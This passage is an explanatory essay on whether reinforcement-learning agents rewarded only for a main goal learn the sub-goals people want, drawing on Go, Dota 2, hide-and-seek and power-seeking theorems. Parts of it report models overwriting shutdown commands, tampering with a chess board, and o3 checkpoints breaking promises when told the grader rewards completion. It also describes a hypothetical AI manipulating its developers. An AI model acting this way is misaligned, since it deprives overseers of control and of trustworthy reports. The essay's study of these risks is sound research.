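# Whether agents rewarded only for a main goal learn the sub-goals people want

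## What is an agent taught when only its main goal is rewarded?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for how it did, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots and, more recently, language models. In many of these projects the score depends on a single outcome, such as winning the game or passing a set of software tests. That outcome is the agent's main goal, and a score that depends only on progress towards it or success at it is called a task reward.

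People nearly always want more from an agent than its main goal. They want a delivery robot not to scratch the walls, and a coding assistant to write code that a colleague can read and to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. Such behaviour may or may not help with the main goal, and the task reward has no separate term for it. Some of it consists of sub-goals, which are intermediate results or skills on the way to the main goal or alongside it. Whether an agent learns any of this from the task reward alone is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

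### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a number that is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses: for every state, the policy gives each available action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game or one delivery. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the return of such a run as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

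G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. If the only reward in the episode is R, received after k steps, the return is γᵏR.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode might run for ever, and it also favours reaching the goal soon. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction will end at the next step, which is a reason to give distant rewards less weight.

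Training aims at a high expected return, which is the return averaged over all the chance events in the environment and in the policy itself. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so several policies can be optimal at once. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that reward signals alone determine whether a decision is optimal, so a policy can be optimal in this sense and still dismay the people who commissioned it.

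### How a reward changes behaviour

The usual technique for language models, and a common one elsewhere, is the policy gradient. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters. Training repeats a loop: run some episodes with the present policy, compute their returns, then shift the parameters a little. For each action a that the agent took in a state s, the shift follows

G × ∇ log π(a|s)

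where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable, and the return sets how far to move. In Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) the plain-language version is that the method computes which parameters contributed to an action and whether to make that action more or less likely in future. Most implementations first subtract a baseline from G, roughly the return that the agent gets on average. Episodes that went better than usual then make their actions likelier, and episodes that went worse make them less likely.

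This update doesn't identify which action earned the reward, so it reinforces every action that came before, including mistakes. Marvin Minsky had this problem with an early learning machine, the Snarc, which had to find its way through a maze while avoiding a predator. As he recalls in *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, one component might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at the next, and a reward at the end made both decisions more likely. The machine solved easy problems quickly but never learned to solve hard ones. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is known as credit assignment.

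Repetition reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. A pointless detour occurs in both failed and successful runs, so over many episodes the updates for and against it roughly balance. Once training subtracts a suitable baseline, the expected update to an action depends on its advantage, which is the expected return after taking that action minus the expected return from the state as a whole. An action that makes no difference to the return has an advantage of zero, so the reward doesn't consistently make it more or less likely. Its probability may still drift, through luck in the sample or because it shares parameters with another action that does affect the return.

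### One reward for a whole answer

A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A special end token closes the episode. The reward is 1 if the finished text contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and earlier tokens get no reward. Without discounting, the expected return equals the share of questions the model gets right at the first attempt.

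Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program checks the result by comparing it with a known answer or running unit tests on code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by contrast, a second network trained to predict people's preferences supplies the reward, and in supervised fine-tuning the model imitates worked examples. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training with verifiable rewards on a small budget, describes the core step. The model makes several complete attempts at a prompt, a program scores each one, and the update raises the probability of the moves that led to good scores.

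In the standard set-up, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it, all the tokens of a response receive the same reward, for example +1 if the response is correct and −1 if it is not. If a solution of two thousand tokens is correct, the reward therefore reinforces a muddled paragraph as much as the later step that solved the problem. Training can distinguish the two only by comparing the solution with many other attempts.

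Designers still have reasons to reward only the main goal. Extra reward for intermediate steps, known as reward shaping, can speed up learning, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it often leads the agent to collect reward for behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a simple example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends in the reward function produces severe misalignment. Rewarding only the main goal avoids that mistake, but the agent then learns anything else people want only as a by-product, if at all.

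### Being able to, doing, and valuing

Saying that an agent "has learned" to double-check its work could mean that it can double-check, that it did so during training, or that it does so because it values getting things right. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Verma describes a model that seemed to have an ability it didn't use. He fine-tuned it on thousands of expert examples of using a search engine, and in many of them the person found the first results thin and searched again. When given a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma thinks it could have searched again, since it had seen hundreds of examples of people doing so, but had never learned when a second search is worthwhile. He inferred this ability and did not test it, and the model had so far been trained only by imitation, without reward. The same problem matters when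 training with reward, though, because updates can reinforce only what the agent actually does in an episode, not abilities it leaves unused.

It is harder to observe whether an agent has come to value what it does. One workable test is whether it keeps behaving the same way when the behaviour is no longer rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they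 had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two copies widened from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. Someone who had watched only the late copy with the honesty-rewarding grader might well have called the model honest, since it kept its promise about nine times in ten. The gap is a better measure than the absolute rates, because both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its previous level. The researchers suspect this happened because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

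*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, argues that AIs with different motivations could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours: one that pursues reward for its own sake, one with a patchwork of habits tied to particular contexts, and one with some almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that this matters because behaviour that is nearly identical in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use, depending on what motivated it.

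In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. The resulting agent need not value reward, or value tidiness in the way its trainers do. Turner also predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The o3 results are in slight tension with that prediction but do not refute it, because the measure used by Højmark and colleagues does not distinguish an agent that treats the grader's approval as an end from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

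### Four kinds of sub-goal

A task reward can encourage or discourage a sub-goal only through the sub-goal's effect on the return, so we can sort sub-goals by comparing two expected returns. For any sub-goal, let W be the highest expected return a policy can reach while achieving it, and N the highest expected return a policy can reach without achieving it.

| Kind of sub-goal | Condition | Effect of the task reward |
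|---|---|---|
| Required | W > 0, N = 0 | Supports it: no success without it |
| Helpful | W > N > 0 | Supports it, by the margin W − N |
| Neutral | W = N | None |
| Costly | W < N | Works against it |

The task reward supports only instrumental sub-goals, meaning those that are required or helpful. W and N do not depend on how much people want a behaviour. An agent may still fail to learn an instrumental sub-goal, because the table compares the best possible policies, while an agent in training learns only from what it has tried.

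An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a clear neutral case. A language model has to replace each digit of an input according to a rule and give a twelve-digit final answer. The reward program checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose earlier digits are wrong, so a model that copies the hint gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. The purpose of the task was to get the earlier digits right, but doing so has no effect on the reward.

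A sub-goal can also change kind when the designer changes the reward. For example, brevity is neutral without discounting, because a correct answer of 200 tokens earns the same reward as one of 2,000 tokens. Discounting can make it helpful. Ayoub and colleagues prove that when the discount factor γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful answers on average. When they trained models this way, answers to standard mathematics problems got substantially shorter and accuracy stayed about the same.

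How close γ is to 1 matters, though, as one of their examples shows with numbers added. Suppose one policy always succeeds, in three or four steps with equal chance, and another takes two steps but succeeds only 95% of the time. Success earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of γ for each step after the first. The reliable policy has the higher expected return at γ = 0.99 (0.975 against 0.941), but the hasty one does at γ = 0.9 (0.855 against 0.770). Lowering γ therefore makes the extra steps needed for perfect reliability no longer worth taking, even if people value reliability as much as before.

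### A robot, a parcel and a door

The same sorting applies to a physical job. A robot carries a parcel through a building to a recipient. It earns a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and nothing otherwise, and its designers discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The people in the building would like the robot to close a door behind it on the way, but it earns nothing for doing so.

In a building with an airlock, the inner door stays locked until the outer one shuts. A robot that leaves the outer door open never reaches the recipient, so closing it is required. In an ordinary corridor, an office dog often gets out through an open door and blocks the robot's way. Most parcels still arrive, but some arrive late. Closing the door is helpful here because it saves more time on average than it takes.

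Now suppose there is no dog, and the robot can close the door without slowing down by catching the handle with a trailing arm as it rolls past. Closing the door is then neutral, because the parcel arrives at the same step and with the same probability either way. If the robot also has no trailing arm, it must stop, turn round and push the door shut, which delays the delivery and so reduces the discounted reward.

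In all four buildings, the people who live with the draught want the robot to close the door. The buildings differ only in the link between closing the door and delivering the parcels. Someone who knows only that the robot delivers its parcels can be sure that it closes the door in the airlock building, and has some reason to think so in the building with the dog. In the other two buildings, the delivery record gives no such reason.

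A robot in any of these buildings might still close the door. Its designers may have first trained it on demonstrations by considerate people, or it may have kept the habit from an earlier job. If closing the door doesn't reduce the task reward, training on that reward won't remove the habit. The question is whether an agent's success at its main goal is a reason to expect the wanted behaviour, and one robot that closes doors is very little evidence of that.

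## Which sub-goals do agents learn without being rewarded for them?

The robot in the airlock building learns to close a door without being rewarded for it, because it can't deliver its parcel otherwise. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that perception, language, social skill and even general intelligence arise in the same way, because they help an agent collect reward. The four researchers worked at DeepMind, and one, Richard Sutton, co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

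### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective. A vision system, for example, learned to make fewer errors in labelling objects, and a language system learned to parse sentences. Silver and colleagues suggest that a single objective is sufficient if the environment is rich enough. Their hypothesis concerns abilities that appear even though no part of the reward refers to them. It excludes the trivial case in which a designer rewards an ability directly, for example by giving a reward for every object the agent identifies correctly.

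"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. To do so, the squirrel has to identify good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places later. It may also have to bluff about where they are so that other animals don't steal them. Memory and bluffing need no separate reward because they help the squirrel avoid hunger.

Another example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is a measure of cleanliness. It needs perception to distinguish clean utensils from dirty ones, motor control to handle them and memory to find them again. Silver and colleagues add that it also needs language to predict future mess from what people say, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

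The reasoning behind both examples is that an agent in a complex environment needs many different abilities to get a high reward, so an agent that keeps improving its reward must end up with whatever abilities its environment repeatedly requires. On this view, the particular reward hardly matters, because general abilities are required or helpful for almost any main goal. For example, an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects would have to recognise pebbles and understand tides, and to collect very large numbers it might have to persuade people to help or build a company.

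Silver and colleagues are more cautious about whether agents will learn these abilities than about whether a good policy includes them. They conjecture that powerful agents will learn them in practice, but they give no guarantee about how much experience that takes, and they accept that learning can fail in specially constructed environments. In AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*, Sutton said that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

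Their main evidence came from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go programmers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together, discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. Its safe play also shows the limits of the argument. AlphaZero earned as much for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so it had no incentive to win by a lot. Anyone who wanted large wins would have had to reward them.

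### Dota 2 without intermediate rewards

Dota 2 is a harder test than Go because the reward for winning comes so late. In this video game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base towards the enemy. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and an agent that acts on every fourth frame takes about 20,000 actions in that time.

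Skilled Dota players often begin by walking in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the first clash takes place nearer their own tower. OpenAI trained its first one-against-one bot to do this, which is called creep blocking, separately and with a special reward. *OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that a team member later left a two-against-two model training while he went on holiday, and returned to find that it had learned to creep block without being rewarded for it. This is an anecdote about one run, and OpenAI's Dota agents usually earned reward for things like kills as well as for winning. It shows that creep blocking can appear without its own reward, but not that a reward for winning alone would produce it.

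*More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) gives an example that is in some ways more convincing. A professional player noticed that the one-on-one bot had learned to cast certain attacks from outside its opponent's field of vision. Attacks cast this way don't charge the opponent's magic wand, an item that restores health. OpenAI's developers hadn't known about that rule, so they can't have written a reward for exploiting it.

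OpenAI also trained a one-against-one Dota 2 agent without intermediate rewards, giving it only +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Less than a year before OpenAI reported the result, when the company first showed its bot, the blogger Alex Irpan had guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that the reward couldn't be that simple, because "that would be insane". The agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stalled for a while in the middle of training, but it reached the level of semi-professional players, with a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale computed from match results much like chess ratings. OpenAI's best one-against-one bot, which had intermediate rewards, reached 90.

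*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in the full five-against-five game. An agent rewarded only for the result reached a TrueSkill of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written program that beats beginners scores about 100. The version that defeated the world champions in 2019 scored 254, but it used far more computing power, so the gap isn't all due to the reward. A run of the same size with intermediate rewards, which is a fairer comparison, learned much faster.

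Berner and colleagues had to lengthen the agent's time horizon from three minutes to an hour to make the win-only run work. With a three-minute horizon, a win 40 minutes away would count for less than two millionths of its value. The agent coordinated fights well late in the game but played less effectively at the beginning. Perhaps the early moves were too far from the reward, though the researchers didn't test this.

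Not everything that looked like a by-product was one. A professional commentator who played against OpenAI's five-hero team said it felt like "five selfless players". But OpenAI had put selflessness into the reward. Each hero received

r = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

and OpenAI raised the weight τ, which it called team spirit, from 0 to 1 during training. At τ = 1 a hero gains as much from an increase in a teammate's reward as from an equal increase in its own. Before crediting a main goal with some unexpected virtue, one has to read the whole reward function.

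### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for touching them.

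New strategies then appeared in turn, each in response to the other team's latest one:

| Episodes played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box and ride it to the shelter |
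| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Competition explains why the list is so long. Locking the ramps becomes a helpful sub-goal only once the seekers can use a loose ramp to get into the hiders' shelter. The reward function stayed the same throughout, but the opponents' new behavior changed which actions it rewarded. An agent alone in a fixed task has no such pressure and can stop improving once it solves the task.

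Two details weaken the idea that one simple reward was enough. Baker and colleagues added a second term, a penalty of −10 for agents that strayed too far outside the play area, a behaviour that the reward for hiding didn't discourage. The box-riding also depended on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. The researchers list box-riding among several unwanted exploits. Training reinforced it for the same reason it reinforced building shelters, which is that both raised the return.

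The team then tested whether the agents' skills were useful outside the game. They took the trained networks, reset the final layer and trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these with networks without prior training and networks previously rewarded only for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the networks rewarded for exploring on a test of counting objects that had gone out of view.

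The remaining task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although the hiders had spent millions of games building shelters, they learned this task slightly more slowly than networks that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were so entangled that further training couldn't easily reuse them. The agents had certainly learned to build shelters when seekers were coming, but it is much less clear that they had learned shelter-building as a skill they could apply elsewhere.

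### Cleanliness by other means

Silver and colleagues wrote that a policy that maximises cleanliness "must" yield all the abilities on their list. Glukhov (2022) disagrees in *Reward is not enough*, and argues that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, pets, children and parents. To prevent this, a designer has to supply constraints from outside the task and check them again whenever the family gains a pet or a young child. Glukhov adds that a robot can't learn a rule such as "do not kill" by trial and error, because the errors are unacceptable.

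This argument succeeds in showing that the robot may not learn the behaviour its owners want. Encouraging children to make less mess is one way to get a clean kitchen, but if removing the whole family works as well, the robot has no reward-based reason to prefer the first. The argument is weaker as a claim about abilities. A robot that set out to remove a family would still need perception, planning and motor control, and probably more social intelligence than one that washes up. It could do without only a few abilities on the list, such as remembering where the spoons go.

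Silver and colleagues suggest a possible answer in a footnote, where they write that cleanliness might be "judged by occasional human inspection". An inspector who found the children gone would presumably lower the robot's reward. But that inspector would be judging more than cleanliness, so the robot would no longer be rewarded only for its main goal. Occasional inspections would also cover only what the inspector happens to see.

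Glukhov also argues that many criminals would earn more over their lives from legal work, so the pursuit of reward can't explain what they do. This argument is weaker, because Silver and colleagues never equate reward with income.

### Several aims in one number

People usually want several things at once, but a reward is a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that agents should instead receive a vector, a list with one number for each aim. They accept that a single number is enough for some abilities, including knowledge, learning and imitation, but they object that adding up several aims with fixed weights makes certain good compromises impossible to reach.

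Suppose a household scores its cleaning robot from 0 to 10 on cleanliness and on quiet. Vacuuming all day scores (10, 0), staying switched off scores (0, 10), and sweeping by hand scores (4, 4). If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the three policies earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, either vacuuming or staying off earns at least 5, so sweeping never earns the most. Yet a family might well prefer sweeping, because it is the only option that leaves the house neither filthy nor very loud. Such an option lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one aim without a loss on another.

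This problem has two solutions. If only the long-run average matters, a robot that vacuums and rests on alternate days does better than one that sweeps, because it averages (5, 5). If every day has to be tolerable, the designer can give a reward at the end of each day equal to the lower of the two scores, so that sweeping earns 4 and vacuuming or resting earns 0. The problem therefore comes from using weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues mention as only one of the things a single reward can represent.

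Strict priorities are harder to deal with. Suppose the household wants the robot never to risk a child's safety for cleanliness, however large the gain. If an injury deducts M points, the robot should accept an extra risk p of injury for a gain of g points in cleanliness whenever p × M is less than g. Even if M is a million, a gain of one point justifies an extra risk of one in two million. A larger M only lowers the risk the robot should accept for a given gain. An agent that compares safety first, and looks at cleanliness only to break ties, would accept no extra risk for any gain. But it would also give up all cleaning to avoid the slightest risk, which few households would want either.

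A vector reward includes a number for safety or quiet only if somebody thought of it and found a way to measure it. Vamplew and colleagues offer a better way to combine the goals people have specified, but an agent with a vector reward has no more reason than any other agent to pursue the goals people left out.

### One reward for every part of a mind

In his online essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a single reward signal can't sensibly train every part of a brain. A young bird must learn to sing, so better singing should bring more reward. But the bird must also decide how much time to spend practising, and the incentive to practise should be stronger when it sings badly, because it then needs more practice. According to Byrnes, birds evolved a solution in which different parts of the brain receive different reward signals.

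In a second case, Byrnes imagines a man called Ned, whose entire brain adjusts after a bad experience to make it less likely to recur. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less inclined to go camping, which is what the designer intended. He is also less inclined to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. To see the world accurately, Ned needs some parts of his brain to learn from whether their predictions come true, not from whether the outcome is good.

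These cases are evidence against the idea that one reward should train every component directly. They are much weaker evidence against Sutton's claim that reward specifies the problem and leaves the solution open. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow an agent to learn from other signals, such as predictions of what it will observe next, if this helps it get reward. Byrnes grants that evolution, viewed as one long process of maximising reproductive success, did produce perception and language. He considers the hypothesis trivially true of evolution but mostly false of a single animal's lifetime.

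In Byrnes's last case, an advanced AI is designing a solar panel and also telling its developers about its work. If the same reward trains both activities, the system has excellent language skills but no reason to use them honestly, so it may choose its words partly to manipulate the developers in ways that help the solar panel. Byrnes therefore wants the part that chooses words to have a separate reward for clear and honest communication.

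### Abilities and what they are used for

Much of the dispute comes from confusing abilities with behaviours. Silver and colleagues claim that agents learn the abilities that serve their reward, and the game results support this, at least when the agent gets enormous amounts of practice. DeepSeek's language model R1-Zero even began to check its own work, though only its final answers earned reward. But an ability can usually serve many ends. The kitchen robot could use its social intelligence to coax children into tidying up, or to frighten them out of the kitchen. So even if we know the robot will acquire social intelligence, we don't know which of these it will do, and its owners care a great deal about that.

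The hypothesis also makes no prediction about behaviour that doesn't help with the reward. The delivery robot that could close its door without losing any reward already had every ability it needed to do so, and a cleverer robot would have no more reason to close it. Where closing the door takes time, a cleverer robot may learn sooner that it earns more reward by leaving the door open.

Silver and Sutton, who helped propose the hypothesis, later took up this problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which argues that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in a critical reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they concede that training an agent on one reward looks, at first sight, like a poor way to get an all-purpose system that users can steer. They suggest letting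 users guide the reward, which a neural network would compute from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also propose refining reward functions through user feedback.

This could work for closed doors or readable code, if users notice them and react. It would make such behaviour part of what earns reward, rather than relying on it to follow from the main goal. As its title suggests, Byrnes's reply disputes that the proposal solves the problem of getting such agents to do what people want.

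### Sub-goals that nobody wants

If agents learn useful sub-goals without being rewarded for them, they may also learn some that people don't want. Many goals are easier to achieve with more money, time or freedom of action, and nearly all are easier if nobody switches the agent off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few sub-goals.

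Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems. Their core argument is a counting argument. Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a single state in which it will stay forever, such as being switched off. Going right lets it choose between two states and stay in either. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states, and in four of them the best state is on the right. If all six are equally likely, an optimal agent that cares about the long run is more likely to go right than left.

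They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect, and E averages over many possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

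The main theorem extends the counting argument to larger environments and to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For most reward functions, such agents tend to head for the larger set of possible final situations. Being shut down is usually only one of many final situations, so they tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an agent can still reach thousands of outcomes if it stays alive, but only one if it lets a ghost catch it immediately. Staying alive is therefore better for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the real Pac-Man score.

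The same pressure can also favour behaviour that people want. Turner and colleagues consider a robot in a room with a vase, and their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it permanently removes options. But the result describes most reward functions, not all, so it gives little assurance that a particular robot will avoid breaking the vase. If a delivery robot's parcel is behind the vase and going around takes longer, its reward may well favour breaking the vase.

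The power-seeking argument is also weakest in its claim about "most" reward functions. The theorems give equal weight to every reassignment of rewards to states, but designers choose their reward functions with some care, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments, and they had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it away from others. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) summarises later theorems that extend the argument to other kinds of decision-maker and, under simplifying assumptions, to trained agents that are not optimal.

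Philosophers disagree about how strong the case for instrumental convergence remains. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), examines the leading defences of the idea, including these theorems, and concludes that none is strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), argues that the idea contains an important element of truth and predicts behaviour best when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. These positions are compatible, since agents can have a general tendency to prefer more options that is much too weak to make them seize control of anything.

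Some language models have behaved in ways that fit the theory in experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes a test in which models were ordered to shut down partway through a series of mathematics problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases even after explicit instructions not to. In another test, models playing against a strong chess program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told in the prompt that they couldn't win by normal play. If training rewarded only finished problems, a model that allowed a shutdown would lose reward, which could explain the first result. The tests can't confirm this explanation, because they show what trained models did but not which part of their training taught them to do it.

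## Why can an agent earn full reward and still lack wanted behaviour?

An agent can earn all the reward on offer and still leave out something people want, which is a more ordinary failure than overwriting a shutdown command. This can happen through indifference, when the wanted behaviour doesn't affect the reward, or through competition, when the behaviour takes time or other resources that the main goal needs.

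The parcel robot illustrates both. Suppose it reaches the recipient in 4 steps if it leaves the door open, and in 5 if it stops to close the door. As before, a delivery earns 10, and the designers discount this reward by a factor of 0.9 per step.

| What happens | Steps | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves the door open | 4 | 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.561 | 10 |
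| Robot closes the door | 5 | 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.905 | 10 |
| Robot leaves the door open and the dog gets in the way | 6 | 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.314 | 10 |

With discounting and no dog, closing the door reduces the robot's return by 0.656, or a tenth. A robot that began with the habit of closing doors would gradually lose it, and would be improving by its designers' measure. Without discounting, both routes earn 10, so the reward does not favour closing the door or leaving it open.

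Adding the dog reverses the first result. If an open door always leads to a 6-step delivery, the robot earns more reward by closing it (5.905 against 5.314) and learns to do so. If the dog gets out only some of the time, closing the door earns more once the chance of meeting the dog is above about 53%. This result also depends on the discount. Without it, a late parcel earns as much as a prompt one, so the robot has no reason to close the door even with the dog there. Designers who remove the discount to stop the robot from hurrying past doors therefore also remove its incentive to close them where that would save time.

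### One reward, many optimal policies

In the undiscounted case, both routes are optimal, and so is any mixture of them, so a robot that closes the door one time in seven also earns full reward. The set of optimal policies is often much larger. On an open grid, a robot that has to go ten squares east and ten squares north can choose among 184,756 shortest routes, which all earn the same reward at any discount factor. Its owner may want it to pass the kitchen on the way, but the reward doesn't favour the routes that do.

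In a small experiment, Lee (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a target on a grid. The agent learned to do this within 5,000 episodes, and late in training it kept to a few similar paths. A second agent, which also earned reward for visiting intermediate points, used a wider range of routes and could usually pass through points the user picked. In a more cramped maze, however, the second agent no longer took nearly the shortest path and often crossed a penalty square, because the extra aims had begun to compete with the main one.

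Extra reward for intermediate steps doesn't always settle which optimal policy the agent learns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue changes to a reward function that leave its set of optimal policies as it was. The best-known one is potential shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ and adds to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ the amount

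γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is 0 in any state that ends the episode. Suppose Φ is 1 whenever the door is shut and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot gains one point when it shuts the door, but loses that point when it delivers the parcel and the episode ends. Both routes are still worth 10. Potential shaping is popular because it can't make a bad policy optimal, and for the same reason it can't break a tie between two optimal ones.

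A designer can instead reward the wanted behaviour directly, but rewards for single steps can't express every wish. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that fits a robot with two doors. The robot's owner wants exactly one door closed, so that some air still moves, and doesn't mind which. The reward at each door depends only on what the robot does there. Suppose that closing only the first door and closing only the second both earn the highest possible total, M. Those two totals add up to 2M. Closing both doors and closing neither use the same four rewards in a different arrangement, so their totals also add up to 2M. Neither total can be more than M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes the two wanted policies optimal therefore makes the two unwanted ones optimal as well. A reward at the second door that also depended on what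 the robot did at the first would avoid the problem.

Abel and colleagues also tested the usual reward for a familiar grid task. An agent crosses a grid of four squares by three, earning +1 at a goal and −1 in a fire, and slips sideways 35% of the time. The researchers wanted it to follow one of two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies steer only in directions where a slip would be safe, and they rely on lucky slips to make progress. Over 50 runs, agents trained on the usual reward came close to the cautious policies but on average didn't quite match them. When the researchers computed a reward from the list of acceptable policies, agents quickly learned one of them. The method runs efficiently and detects when no suitable reward exists. But it requires a complete description of the environment and a list of every acceptable policy, and a designer who has both has little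 need to train an agent.

### How training treats two equal successes

A set of optimal policies leaves open which one the agent will actually learn. That depends on the training algorithm, and one common choice for language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format. GRPO then uses the average reward of the group as its baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

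Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

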